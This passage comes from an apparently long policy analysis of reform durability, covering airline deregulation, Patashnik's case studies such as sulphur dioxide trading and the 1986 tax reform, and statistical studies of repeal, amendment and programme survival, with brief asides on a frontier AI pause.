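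Finally, people who wanted the old rules back had no agency that could restore them. The Board's fare and route staff had gone, and the Department of Transportation had inherited other functions. The Department could add narrow rules. In 1984, for example, the government began to regulate how airline-owned booking systems displayed competitors' flights, and it dropped those rules in 2004 after travellers had begun to buy tickets online. But to bring back general control of fares and entry, Congress would have had to pass a new law and build a new agency.

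### What the towns and workers received

Legislators from rural states worried that airlines would abandon small towns. The Act therefore guaranteed air service for ten years to every city listed on an airline's certificate, according to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*. The Board set a minimum level of service for each town that needed one, and it could pay an airline to provide that service if none would do so without a subsidy. Congress meant this programme, Essential Air Service, to end in the 1980s. It still exists because the towns' members of Congress defend it, an example of what Wilson calls client politics.

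It did not satisfy everyone. In written testimony to a Senate antitrust subcommittee, Vanderbilt University law professor Ganesh Sitaraman (2025) quotes Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who said he was "truly sorry for having voted for deregulation" because his state had lost flights and fares had soared. Sitaraman adds that the programme covers only the smallest markets and that its funding is constantly under threat. Larger places such as Toledo and New Haven have since lost all daily flights by major airlines.

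The Act gave workers two concessions. It promised monthly payments and priority in hiring to long-serving employees who lost their jobs because of deregulation, but Congress never funded the payments. It also cancelled, on the day it became law, a strike-insurance scheme that airlines had run since 1958. Members of the scheme compensated any member shut down by a strike, and some airlines apparently earned more during a strike than in normal times. The Act allowed a replacement only on unattractive terms, including no payment for the first thirty days of a strike and binding arbitration if the strikers asked for it. This change made strikes more expensive for employers and, unlike the monthly payments, didn't need funding from a later Congress.

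### How much travellers gained

Air fares were already falling before the 1978 Act, though supporters of deregulation usually start with the fall that came after it. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of Airline Deregulation* (2018) puts that fall at more than 40 per cent after inflation between 1978 and 2017. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the average price of flying a mile fell by 2.0 per cent a year in the decade after 1978 and by 2.1 per cent a year in the decade before. Traffic also grew faster before the Act than after it.

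A better test compares actual fares with what the Board would have allowed. Shortly before deregulation, the Board adopted a formula that set fares based on distance and the industry's costs, and the Department of Transportation still updates it. In 2011 actual fares were about 26 per cent below the formula fares, which implies that passengers gained about $31 billion that year.

That estimate depends on an old assumption. The formula supposes that planes fly 55 per cent full, but in 2011 they flew 83 per cent full, so 1.51 times as many passengers shared each flight. If 80 per cent of a flight's costs are the same however many people are on board, the cost per passenger falls to

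0.2 + 0.8 / 1.51 ≈ 0.73

of its former level. The formula fare would then be 27 per cent lower, and the entire gain would vanish. This correction is probably too harsh on deregulation, because planes became fuller largely as a result of price competition, and the Board had suppressed that. On the other hand, passengers on full planes have less room and fewer alternatives when something goes wrong. Actual fares were also already about 15 per cent below the formula in 1977, and allowing for that alone removes about half of the estimated gain.

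The gains were uneven as well. Fares fell more on long routes than on short ones and stayed higher at airports dominated by one airline. Almost a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare for their route. Borenstein and Rose nonetheless conclude that there is "little reason to second-guess airline deregulation", though they accept that the transition was long and some people lost.

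### Other explanations for its survival

The Act may have lasted in part because legislators feared that voters would blame them if new controls raised fares. That fear could have discouraged a repeal even without organised passengers, and the histories do not describe a passenger movement to protect the Act. Travellers would have struggled to trace their savings to the law, because fares were falling at about the same pace in 1985 as in 1975.

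Technology explains some of the fall in fares, but it does not explain well why the law survived. Jets had cut costs under the Board too, and the Board encouraged airlines to buy them. The pricing software was valuable only because airlines were free to vary their fares. Internet booking arrived in the late 1990s, more than a decade after the Board was abolished.

Economic ideas are a more plausible explanation. Economists had criticised the Board since 1949, and by 1975 some of its own staff agreed with them. One lawyer there turned against regulation after his superiors told him which airline had won a route and left him to invent the reasons. *The Curious Origins of Airline Deregulation* (2020) traces the same distrust of regulators to the New Left and the counterculture of the 1960s. This shared distrust helps explain why politicians as different as Kennedy and Gerald Ford supported reform.

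Ideas are a less convincing explanation for why the reform lasted, because some of the most important ones turned out to be wrong. Reformers had believed that new airlines could easily challenge established ones and that large airlines had no great advantage over small ones. In 1988 Kahn listed the "surprises" of deregulation, including renewed concentration in the industry and worse service. The Act remained in place despite these admissions. But many economists still thought it an improvement on regulation by the Board, so the ideas behind it had lost only some of their credibility.

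The last rival explanation is inertia, the difficulty of passing a new law, but inertia had also protected the Board for four decades. Closing the Board changed the effect of inaction by Congress, which had kept fares controlled before 1978 but left them uncontrolled after 1984. Congress also continued to legislate on aviation. It passed a rescue package after the attacks of September 2001, supported the airlines again during the COVID-19 pandemic, and extended Essential Air Service past its intended end. It had several opportunities to restore control of fares and entry but did not take them.

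Patashnik's explanation is better than inertia because it also predicts how the airlines would behave. The industry had once relied on federal control of its prices, and many airlines had defended the Board. But when the Department of Transportation ordered airlines in April 2024 to show baggage and change fees at the point of sale, they sued, and a federal appeals court suspended the rule. The lawsuit is limited evidence, since a company can oppose consumer rules and still welcome rules that keep out competitors. One case is not enough to measure how much inertia and new investment each contributed, and the two probably reinforced each other.

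### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

Deregulation has remained controversial. Sitaraman testified to senators on 30 September 2025 that the industry had become fragile and too concentrated. The four largest airlines carried 51 per cent of traffic in 1977 and 68 per cent in the year to June 2025. Delta has 74 per cent of the market at its Atlanta hub, and American has 67 per cent at its Charlotte hub. Sitaraman blamed deregulation for repeated bankruptcies, public rescues and the loss of service to smaller cities.

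His remedies would restore parts of the old system. No airline could hold more than a fixed share, perhaps 30 per cent, of the market at a large airport. The four largest airlines would take turns choosing cities with little or no service, and each would have to serve its cities at a capped price based on distance. Congress would also ban fares tailored to the individual customer and let states regulate airlines again.

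*Testimony of Kristian Stout to the House Judiciary Antitrust Subcommittee* (2026) makes the opposite case. It accepts that the industry is concentrated but blames the restrictions that survived deregulation or came after it. Regulators gave established airlines free landing rights at the busiest airports and still protect their claims to them. Foreign investors may hold no more than 25 per cent of an American airline's voting shares, and foreign airlines may not fly domestic routes. The testimony also argues that consumer rules burden low-cost airlines with thin margins the most.

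Stout's main example was Spirit, a low-fare airline that JetBlue had agreed to buy. The government sued to protect competition, and a judge blocked the merger in January 2024. Spirit went bankrupt twice and stopped flying on 2 May 2026. He did not claim that the ruling caused the collapse. Spirit had also suffered from engine problems, rising fuel costs and cheaper tickets from the big airlines, and it had lost about $2 billion since 2020. He wanted courts to ask how long a struggling airline is likely to remain a serious competitor before they assume that blocking a merger will keep it competing.

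The two witnesses were partly measuring different things. A passenger chooses among the airlines on one route, so national shares can mislead. Borenstein and Rose measured concentration on individual routes with an index that equals 1 when a single airline carries everyone and 0.5 when two airlines split the traffic equally. The average fell from about 0.55 in 1980 to 0.41 in 1986, then rose to about 0.46 in 2008 to 2011. The typical route had lost some of the gains of the early 1980s but was still more competitive than it had been soon after the Act. Those figures predate the merger of American and US Airways and the loss of Spirit, so they are too old to settle the argument about today's market.

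Neither witness asked Congress to bring back the Board. Stout wanted to extend deregulation. Sitaraman, a severe critic of the Act, wanted to add duties and limits on top of it, but he would still have let new airlines enter the market and left most fares to the airlines. A reform can evidently become very hard to undo while experts still disagree about how much good it did.

The Act's durability depended on its opening an activity that airlines wanted to enter and expand. Many laws do not do this, and a frontier AI pause would not. Airlines began investing in the activity before the Board had closed, and the hubs and pricing systems they built kept their value only while they remained free to choose routes and fares.

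## Case comparisons: reforms that eroded, were repealed or changed form

Most of the other reforms in Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* fared worse than airline deregulation. Companies won back tax breaks, farmers won back subsidies, and a health insurance law lasted 16 months. A market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide looked like a success when the book came out in 2008, but it collapsed over the next few years.

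Patashnik calls a reform sustainable if it keeps its structure and its core principles still guide later changes. That standard is stricter than durability, because a reform can lose its original method and still keep its main effect. Comparing the cases requires knowing who lost, what each reform gave its potential defenders, which old institutions stayed in place, and what happened afterwards.

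### The Tax Reform Act of 1986

President Reagan signed the Tax Reform Act on 22 October 1986, after hundreds of lobbyists had tried to stop it in committee. Large companies and wealthy investors lost dozens of tax shelters and other tax breaks. Congress used the extra revenue to cut tax rates for millions of people on low and middle incomes without adding to the deficit.

The lower rates benefited many taxpayers but did little to organise them, since no single new tax break cost any one of them enough to be worth opposing. In *Reinventing Reform*, a review of Patashnik's book, Kamarck cites a presidential panel's count of more than 15,000 changes to the tax code between the Act and 2005. A count like this includes trivial changes, but Kamarck writes that many of the 15,000 hindered or reversed parts of the reform.

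The committees that wrote tax bills kept their old procedures. Patashnik and Zelizer add that the reformers created no new budget institutions or campaign finance limits to protect the Act from later lobbying. The erosion began before the presidency changed parties. George H. W. Bush, who was Reagan's vice-president when the Act passed, pressed for new corporate tax breaks after he won the presidency in 1988. Politicians of both parties later added tax preferences for capital gains, education savings and the energy industry.

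Part of the reform lasted. According to Patashnik, tax shelters for individuals remained under control, but those for corporations multiplied. Robert Packwood, who had steered the bill through the Senate as chairman of its finance committee, said he felt "like crying" about what had happened to it.

### The Freedom to Farm Act of 1996

Ten years later, Congress tried to reduce farmers' reliance on subsidies with the Freedom to Farm Act. Both parties praised the Act when it passed, but substantial subsidies had returned by 2002. According to Kamarck, the immediate cause was a fall in farm prices. The Act had not caused the fall, but the fall gave farmers an urgent reason to ask for help.

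They could ask through the same channels as before. Kamarck groups the Act with the 1986 tax reform because neither changed the politics that had produced the original problem. Taxpayers gained from lower subsidies, but each of them gained very little.

Congress could restore farm subsidies just by passing another farm bill, which it does every few years, whereas it would have needed a new agency to restore control of air fares. We cannot tell from this case how much the surviving institutions mattered on their own, because farm prices fell at the same time. If prices had stayed high for another decade, the Act might have looked durable.

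### The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988

This law extended Medicare's coverage, including for prescription drugs. Reagan had agreed to support it only if older people paid for it themselves. A higher premium for Medicare's voluntary insurance covered a third of the cost. Better-off pensioners paid the rest through an extra premium that rose with their income tax, up to $800 for the richest. According to the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Sustaining Health Care Reform*, they had to start paying at once for benefits they would receive later. Congress repealed the law 16 months after passing it.

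In explaining the revolt, Patashnik and Zelizer stress the role of the false claim that everyone would pay $800, and note that even the highest premium was less than the insurance value of the benefits. Kamarck stresses that wealthy pensioners objected to paying for cover they already had. Both accounts can be right, because insurance that is worth more than $800 to someone with no cover is worth much less to someone whose existing policy pays the same bills. Many richer pensioners therefore had a real grievance, while poorer ones were misled about a law that would have helped them most. Support fell sharply in both groups. The delay in benefits probably made the false claim harder to answer, since few pensioners had yet received anything in return for the premium.

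Patashnik told Grossmann, in *Can Democrats design social programs that survive?*, that the law had "collapsed of its own weight". But laws that charge people early do not always fail. In the same interview, Patashnik said that the Affordable Care Act had also imposed visible costs years before its main benefits arrived. It lost several provisions but survived. Social Security had the same problem at first, but Congress fixed it before opponents could exploit it.

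The Medicare law could be repealed without pressure from a powerful old agency. It depended on the support of the same people who paid for it, and they could compare the new cover with what they already had. Legislators appear to have learned from this. When Congress added a drug benefit to Medicare in 2003, it made participation voluntary.

### The procurement reforms of the 1990s

The Clinton administration tried to change how the federal government bought goods and services. Under the old system, officials protected themselves by following detailed rules. The military's specification for chocolate chip cookies ran to 20 pages, and buying a roll of sticky tape could require three competing bids. The reformers wanted officials to look for the best value and use more of their own judgement.

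The main losers were lawyers who specialised in bid protests, the formal challenges that disappointed companies bring against contract awards. The reform closed a forum that had been favourable to protests over information technology contracts. It also gained support from many career officials, who welcomed the extra discretion, and from technology companies that had not usually sold to the government and now found new business there.

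Kelman, in *How to sustain reforms*, describes Patashnik's verdict as mixed. The older interest groups remained, and the protest lawyers stayed in business. Members of Congress still gained more attention from a scandal than from a good purchase, which gave officials a reason to avoid risks. The practical changes lasted, with officials still using government credit cards for small purchases and most of the military specifications gone. But the attempt to make officials bolder faded, and they returned to focusing on correct procedure.

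Patashnik calls one form of this erosion smothering, in which the original reforms remain formally in place while later policies defeat their purpose. The credit cards may have avoided this because they saved officials work every day and exposed them to little risk of blame.

Kelman led these reforms as head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, and Kamarck ran the wider "reinventing government" programme that included them. Both had a personal interest in judging the reforms favourably, so their agreement that the new culture did not take hold deserves some weight.

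### How sulphur dioxide trading worked

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which forms acid rain. Congress set out in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to cut annual emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. The costs fell mainly on companies that burned high-sulphur coal, most of them in the eastern half of the country. The amendments still passed the Senate by 89 votes to 11 and the House by 401 to 21.

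Earlier pollution laws had usually required companies to install particular equipment or set the same emission limit for a whole class of plants. The new programme gave each plant allowances, each permitting one ton of emissions. A plant that emitted less than its allocation could sell the spare allowances or save them for later years, while one that emitted more had to buy extra allowances.

Suppose two plants each emit 100 tons and receive 80 allowances. Plant A can remove a ton for $100, and Plant B for $500. Without trading, each removes 20 tons, at a combined cost of

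20 × $100 + 20 × $500 = $12,000.

With trading, Plant A removes 40 tons for $4,000 and sells its 20 spare allowances to Plant B. Together the two plants still emit 160 tons, but removing the other 40 tons costs a third as much as it would without trading. At $300 per allowance, Plant A earns $6,000 from the sale and Plant B saves $4,000 compared with cleaning up its own emissions.

The SO2 allowance trading programme began in 1995 with the 263 most polluting generating units. From 2000, it covered about 3,200 units under a national cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, give two reasons why the government gave most allowances away instead of auctioning them. Power companies would have fought an auction, and free allowances let legislators favour particular companies or regions without changing total emissions, which the cap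 fixed.

The law therefore compensated the losers with allowances they could sell. Companies saved allowances, adapted boilers to low-sulphur coal and installed scrubbers, so many had invested in the programme. Patashnik expects this kind of investment to protect a reform, and he counted emissions trading among the reforms that had lasted. However, the allowances had less legal protection than the word "market" suggests, because the drafters wrote into the statute that an allowance was not a property right.

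For about a decade the programme worked very well. Power station emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, although the plants generated 25 per cent more electricity from coal. Continuous monitoring and a $2,000 fine for each excess ton kept compliance close to 100 per cent. However, about a third of the early reductions occurred because Congress had already deregulated railway freight, which made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana.

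### How the market collapsed

Congress had expected the programme mainly to protect lakes and forests. During the 1990s, researchers found that sulphur dioxide also forms fine particles that damage human health. Later estimates put the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, more than 95 per cent of them from better health, and its costs at no more than $2 billion. These figures gave the government a strong reason to cut emissions further, but the 1990 law fixed the cap and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) no authority to lower it.

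President George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002, and his bill died in committee in March 2005. Two months later, EPA tried to get the same result under another part of the Clean Air Act. Its new rule required plants in the affected eastern states to hand over three allowances for every ton instead of one. Companies could use their saved allowances in the new scheme, so prices rose. An allowance sold for $273 in EPA's 2004 auction, $703 in the 2005 auction and more than $1,200 at the peak later that year. Hurricanes and damaged railway lines added to the increase.

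North Carolina, several other states and a number of power companies sued over the rule in 2006. Under the Clean Air Act, each state must stop its emissions from interfering with air quality in other states. With unlimited trading, a plant could keep polluting a neighbouring state as long as it bought enough allowances. In July 2008, a federal appeals court struck down the rule, and the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The court later let the rule operate until EPA could replace it. The replacement, completed in 2011, gave each state its own cap and allowed little trading between states.

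By then hardly anyone needed a federal allowance. The lowest winning bid in EPA's *2011 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2011) was $2. In EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025), one bidder bought all 250,000 allowances for a cent each. Nobody bid in March 2026, according to EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026).

The companies that held allowances did not save the market. Their interests probably differed, since a company with spare allowances gained from a tight cap and a high price, while a company that needed to buy them lost. Some power companies were among those that sued. The threat also came through the courts, where influence in Congress was of limited use. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration appealed the ruling, so the holders would have needed a new law to restore unlimited trading.

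They were unlikely to get one. In 1990, 87 per cent of House Republicans voted for the amendments. When the House passed a bill to create a similar market for carbon dioxide in 2009, only 4 per cent of Republicans supported it, and conservative opponents called the idea "cap-and-tax". The party's support fell even though emissions trading had a good record and, as Schmalensee and Stavins point out, Republican administrations had developed and promoted it.

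The fixed cap also contributed to the collapse. It protected the programme from a government that wanted to weaken it, but also kept EPA from responding to new evidence on health. When the agency turned to another part of the law, states' obligations to one another under that part conflicted with unrestricted trading. If Congress had given EPA authority to lower the cap as evidence changed, the market might have survived, though a hostile administration might then have tried to raise the cap.

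### What survived the market

Emissions continued to fall after the market collapsed, from 5.17 million tons in 2010 to 0.60 million in 2024, according to EPA's *Power Plant Data Highlights* (2025). The cap in the 1990 law is about fifteen times the 2024 figure, so it no longer restrains the industry as a whole. Later rules and coal plant closures took over much of the cap's role in limiting emissions.

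The trading law is still in force. PolicyRisk's *EPA Hikes Fines for Polluting Power Plants* (2025) gives a penalty of about $5,053 for each excess ton emitted in 2025, when a permit to emit a ton sold for one cent. The reform failed by Patashnik's standard, because trading was its core principle and has almost stopped. It could be called durable on air quality, since emissions have stayed far below their 1990 level. But the original law now does little to keep them there, and a later government can weaken the newer rules that do.

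Events in 2025 showed the risk. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly 2026) reports that sulphur dioxide emissions from coal plants rose by 18 per cent that year, from about 597,000 to 705,000 tons, though they were still well below the level of a decade earlier. Experts Reilly interviewed pointed to rising demand for electricity, partly from data centres. An EPA spokesperson dismissed the criticism as "cherry-picking" one year from a long decline.

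NRDC's *Coal Pollution Spikes After Trump's Free Pass to Pollute* also blames federal policy. The environmental group, which is suing the administration, calculates that coal plants emitted about 7 per cent more sulphur dioxide per unit of electricity. Emissions rose by 24 per cent at the 71 plants that President Trump had exempted from tighter limits on mercury and other toxic pollutants. But those limits were not due to take effect until 2027, so the exemptions did not directly permit the extra pollution in 2025. The plants that asked for exemptions may already have been the most likely to run older equipment harder or cut back on pollution controls.

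Companies had just reported their largest percentage increase in years, but still nobody bid in the March 2026 allowance auction because the old cap was too high to constrain them.

### The cases side by side

| Reform | Who lost | What possible defenders gained | What stayed in place | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline deregulation, 1978 | Protected airlines and their workers | Freedom to choose routes and fares | Separate safety regulation, but not the agency that set fares | Lasted |
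| Tax Reform Act, 1986 | Companies and investors with tax breaks | Lower tax rates for millions of people | Congress's procedures for tax bills | Eroded as tax breaks returned |
| Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, 1988 | Better-off pensioners | Wider health cover, much of it later | The cover that better-off pensioners already had | Repealed after 16 months |
| Sulphur dioxide trading, 1990 | Power companies burning high-sulphur coal | Free allowances that they could sell | Other parts of the Clean Air Act, including states' duties to one another | Market collapsed, but emissions stayed low |
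| Procurement reforms, 1990s | Lawyers who brought bid protests | Discretion for officials and sales for new suppliers | Older interest groups and Congress's interest in scandal | Practical changes lasted, but the new culture faded |
| Freedom to Farm Act, 1996 | Farmers who relied on subsidies | Small savings for each taxpayer | The politics of farm bills | Substantial subsidies returned by 2002 |

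The comparison broadly fits Patashnik's theory. The most durable reform abolished the agency that had protected its opponents, and companies then made investments based on the new conditions. Tax reform and farm reform left familiar political channels open and gave nobody a large stake in closing them.

The other cases complicate the theory. The procurement reformers abolished an old institution and attracted new suppliers, but officials became cautious again. Under sulphur dioxide trading, companies held a valuable asset and invested for years, but this did not save the market. To protect a reform, new supporters seem to need a shared interest in the particular rule under attack and a way to influence the body that can change it.

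### How much six cases can prove

Andrea Campbell is a political scientist who studied how Social Security drew older Americans into politics. In a review essay that Patashnik and Zelizer quote, she criticises much of the research on policy feedback for "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome the research is trying to explain. Researchers who study only laws that gained strong defenders may find that all of those laws provided visible benefits. But they cannot tell whether the benefits won the laws their defenders unless they also study laws that provided visible benefits and gained no defenders.

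Patashnik described a similar mistake in his interview with Grossmann. People think government programmes last forever because they see Social Security and the interstate highways but not the programmes that disappeared.

Patashnik answers part of Campbell's complaint by comparing failures with successes, which lets readers check whether a supposed cause of durability was missing where a reform failed. Support from both parties did not protect the Freedom to Farm Act, and large majorities did not protect the Medicare law, so neither feature guarantees that a reform will last.

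It is much harder to show which feature made the difference in a successful case. Suppose five things might matter: whether an old agency closed, whether companies invested, whether benefits arrived quickly, whether both parties supported the law, and whether economic conditions stayed favourable. If each is a yes or no, there are 32 possible combinations, and six cases can cover at most six. Several favourable features occurred together in the airline case, where the Board closed, airlines invested, fares were falling and most economists approved.

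Choosing cases with hindsight creates another problem. A researcher who already knows that a reform lasted may look harder for signs that it changed politics. If the researcher also counts the reform's survival as one of those signs, the theory cannot be disproved. The closure of an agency is good evidence because it has a date and anyone can verify it. A claim that a reform "reconfigured the political dynamic" needs equally independent evidence, preferably from before the outcome was known.

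Whether a reform appears durable also depends on when the researcher stops looking. Freedom to Farm would have looked more durable in 1997 than in 2002. Kamarck, writing after President Obama took office in 2009, still described emissions trading as a reform that had survived, although the court had already ruled against the interstate rule. The market's later collapse tested Patashnik's theory on events he could not have used to build it. The result was mixed, since the companies' investments failed to protect the market but the cut in pollution continued.

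Patashnik did not draw his cases at random, so they also provide little evidence of how often reforms fail. They cannot show how the same laws would have fared elsewhere either, because all six were American, and American courts and congressional committees played a large part in several. In a country where one party controls the legislature and courts rarely overturn regulations, opponents might have fewer ways to wear down a law but an easier time repealing it after an election.

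None of the six laws prohibited a profitable activity outright. Sulphur dioxide trading came closest, because it capped pollution, but power companies could still sell as much electricity as their customers wanted. AI companies would probably have a stronger reason to fight a frontier AI pause than most power companies had to fight the sulphur dioxide cap. Compensating them with permits to continue the paused work would weaken the pause.

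## Statistical studies of repeal, amendment and termination

Other political scientists have tracked what happened to many laws to measure how often reforms fail. Some counted the federal programmes that ended, while others counted the major laws that Congress amended or repealed. Because these events are not equivalent, a law can look durable by one count and fragile by another.

### The yearly chance of ending

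Several of these researchers use survival analysis, a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with an illness or after an operation. Applied to laws, it estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a law still in force at the start of a year will end during that year. Researchers can also estimate the hazard of another event, such as a first major amendment.

Suppose 1,000 programmes each have a 1 per cent chance of termination every year. About 10 end in the first year, leaving 990, and slightly fewer than 10 end in the second. If the yearly chance is h and stays the same, the share left after t years is

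(1 − h)^t

so after ten years 0.99^10, or about 90 per cent, of the programmes remain. Small differences in the yearly chance become large over time.

| Yearly chance of ending | Left after 10 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% |
| 4% | 66% | 29% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% |

Survival analysis can also include laws that are still in force when a study ends, even though their eventual lifetimes are unknown. Averaging only the completed lifetimes would leave out the most durable laws and underestimate how long laws last. Survival analysis instead counts each law for the years in which the researcher could observe it, whether or not it ended.

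The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the survival of American federal programmes. According to Patashnik's summary of their result in his interview for the Niskanen Center, a programme has a 4 to 5 per cent chance of ending or changing into something else in each of its first ten years. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of new programmes would end or change within a decade, and the share that ended outright would be smaller.

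Patashnik added that programmes are most vulnerable in their first decade. Policy feedback theory predicts this, since a programme needs time to acquire defenders. But the same pattern can appear even if no programme gains any. If half of all new programmes are weak, with an 8 per cent yearly chance of ending, and half are strong, with a 1 per cent chance, the average starts at 4.5 per cent. After ten years most of the weak programmes have ended, and the average among the survivors is about 3.3 per cent, although no single programme has become safer. To show that feedback contributes, a researcher would have to find that the risk falls among programmes that were alike at the start.

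### Repeal and the return of a party to power

No government publication lists the major laws that Congress has repealed, so Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) compiled their own list from old newspapers and reference works for *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*. They found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. These include the repeal of many tax laws in the 1920s, the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and several New Deal laws in the 1990s.

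The chance that a particular major law will be repealed depends on how many such laws are in force as well as on the number of repeals, so the figure of 1.3 does not measure it. If 500 were in force, for example, 89 repeals in 135 years would mean that each had about a 0.13 per cent chance of repeal per year. Outright repeal of a major law would then be much rarer than the changes Berry, Burden and Howell counted.

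Ragusa and Birkhead found that repeal is more likely when the coalition that passed a law has lost its seats and Congress has moved to the left or right, and less likely when the House and Senate are far apart ideologically. Characteristics of the majority party had the largest effects. Repeals were most common when its members agreed with one another and when it had just won control after a long time in the minority.

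The two party effects also reinforce each other. *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (Ragusa, LegBranch, 2015) gives the example of 1995, when Republicans took control of both chambers after being called the "permanent minority". For a majority in that position, the model predicts that an increase of one standard deviation in party unity, roughly the typical difference between one Congress and another, raises the probability of repeal by 208 per cent. If each law otherwise had a 1 per cent chance of repeal each year, the increase would raise that chance to 3.08 per cent, and a two-year Congress would repeal about 61 of every 1,000 laws instead of 20.

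This estimate describes the effect of unity in a party that has returned to the majority after a long absence, so it does not mean that every change of majority triples the risk. When the majority had controlled both chambers for the previous ten years, greater unity had no effect. The figure of 208 per cent is based on limited evidence, because few Congresses have resembled the one elected in 1994. Republicans did, however, repeal several major laws between 1995 and 2000. The best known was Glass-Steagall, the Depression-era law that had kept commercial banks out of most investment banking.

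Winning an election does not guarantee repeal, however. Ragusa and Birkhead's later book, *Congress in Reverse*, starts from the Republicans' failure in 2017 to repeal most of the Affordable Care Act, even though they held the presidency and both chambers and had spent six years promising repeal and holding more than fifty symbolic votes on it. This failure does not refute a probabilistic model. The party had also controlled the House since 2011, so it was not returning from a long absence as it had in 1995.

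Tax laws were among the most likely to be repealed, and Congress often repealed wartime laws soon after the war ended.

### Amendment and divided government

Congress amends laws far more often than it repeals them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why Congress soon changes some significant laws but leaves others as written. They found that, for years after enactment, Congress is more likely to amend a law if it passed under divided government (when different parties held the presidency and at least one chamber of Congress) or when the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also affect the risk of amendment.

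Their explanation is that a strong, unified coalition can write the law it wants and protect it from later change. A mixed coalition has to include terms that some members dislike and may try to remove when they get the chance.

In a summary of a later project on the research-grant database Grantome, Shipan reports that less divisive and less complex laws last longer. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an uncontroversial law can still pass under unified government. Together, the results suggest that the most durable law would be a simple one that a single party could have passed alone but that many members of the other party also supported.

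The project also covered the courts, which had ended unrestricted trading in sulphur dioxide allowances. Laws were more likely to reach the courts if they had passed under divided government and were both divisive and complex. Drafters sometimes add a severability clause, which allows judges to strike down one part of a law and keep the rest. The researchers found these clauses made no difference to how long a law took to reach the courts. They did not report whether the clauses helped laws survive in court.

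Whyman (2016), in *The roots of legislative durability*, appears to reach a different conclusion about compromise. She traced all 268,935 federal provisions passed between 1789 and 2012 and recorded in the United States Code. The most durable provisions had gone through lengthy deliberation, usually in several committees, and Congress had voted on them before the last moments of a session. They also tended to come from bills that legislators could amend freely on the floor and that contained no unrelated provisions. She concludes that laws last best when legislators consult varied sources and reach a substantive compromise.

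Part of the difference may arise because Maltzman and Shipan followed whole laws, while Whyman followed single provisions. Suppose a law has 100 provisions, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of change in a given year. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, so Congress would probably amend the law that year even though, on average, 99 of its provisions would stay the same. Counting only significant amendments reduces this problem, but a long law still gives later legislators more to change.

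Agreement may also refer to different things in the two studies. Whyman measures how thoroughly Congress considered a provision, while Maltzman and Shipan measure which parties held power. These do not always go together, since a government controlled by one party can deliberate for months and a divided one can make a hurried deal in the final week of a session.

### How a programme gets its money

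The American federal budget can be used to test whether a program's legal form affects its durability. Congress must approve discretionary spending every year, while mandatory spending, such as Social Security, continues under existing law unless Congress changes it. Tax expenditures, which are tax breaks that serve a policy purpose, also usually continue without an annual vote.

Kasdin (2018), in *Budgeting Rules and Program Outcomes*, found that tax expenditures last longest, followed by mandatory programmes and then discretionary ones. This order makes sense because opponents can stop a discretionary programme just by keeping its money out of the next budget, but they need a majority for a new law to end a tax break. The need for a new law also helps explain why the Tax Reform Act of 1986 was so unusual, and why the tax breaks that returned afterwards were hard to remove again.

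Health and income-support programmes that began after 1976 were less durable, although the people they serve often need steady help. Science programmes were also less durable, even though research takes years to plan. Stable funding would have been useful in both fields, but this evidently did not protect the programmes.

Kasdin's comparison does not prove that moving a programme from one budget form to another would make it last longer, because Congress does not assign budget forms at random. A well-organised group may win a tax break because it is already powerful, and its power may then protect the tax break. Still, the finding points to a weakness in many regulatory laws. A prohibition may have no expiry date, but if the agency that enforces it depends on annual funding, opponents can attack enforcement every year without changing the prohibition itself.

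### Close votes

*How long do policy changes matter* examines more than 800 state policies that Americans have voted on in close referendums since 1900. It compares policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. Because the votes were so close, the two groups should be much alike in other respects. Comparing laws that passed easily with laws that barely passed can mislead, since the popular laws might have lasted under any conditions.

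Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later. This figure is the difference between policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed, not the share of passed policies that survived. For example, the difference would be 45 points if 75 per cent of the policies that narrowly passed were in force decades later, and 30 per cent of those that narrowly failed were also in force because the state had adopted them by another route.

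Even narrow victories at state referendums had effects that lasted for generations, which makes it harder to dismiss a law because it barely passed. Patashnik and Zelizer's warning about narrow votes may still be sound for legislatures. A state may find it politically awkward to overturn a decision its voters made directly, but Congress has no such reason to respect a close vote by an earlier Congress.

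### Do the statistics contradict the case studies?

The statistical studies focus on who holds office and how a law passed, while Patashnik's cases focus on what the law built or abolished afterwards. Both can be right, because a change of party gives opponents an opportunity to attack a law, and the interests with a stake in the law affect whether they take it and what they lose by doing so.

Conditions at enactment may also influence how much people invest in complying with a law. In Maltzman's account of the project, also on Grantome, he and Shipan observe that rational actors will not make this investment if they expect Congress to rescind or revise the law. Suppose a unified government passes a law that looks secure, so companies invest in complying with it and then have a reason to defend it. The unified government and the investment would be parts of the same process, though a statistical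 study would attribute the law's survival to the first and a case study to the second.

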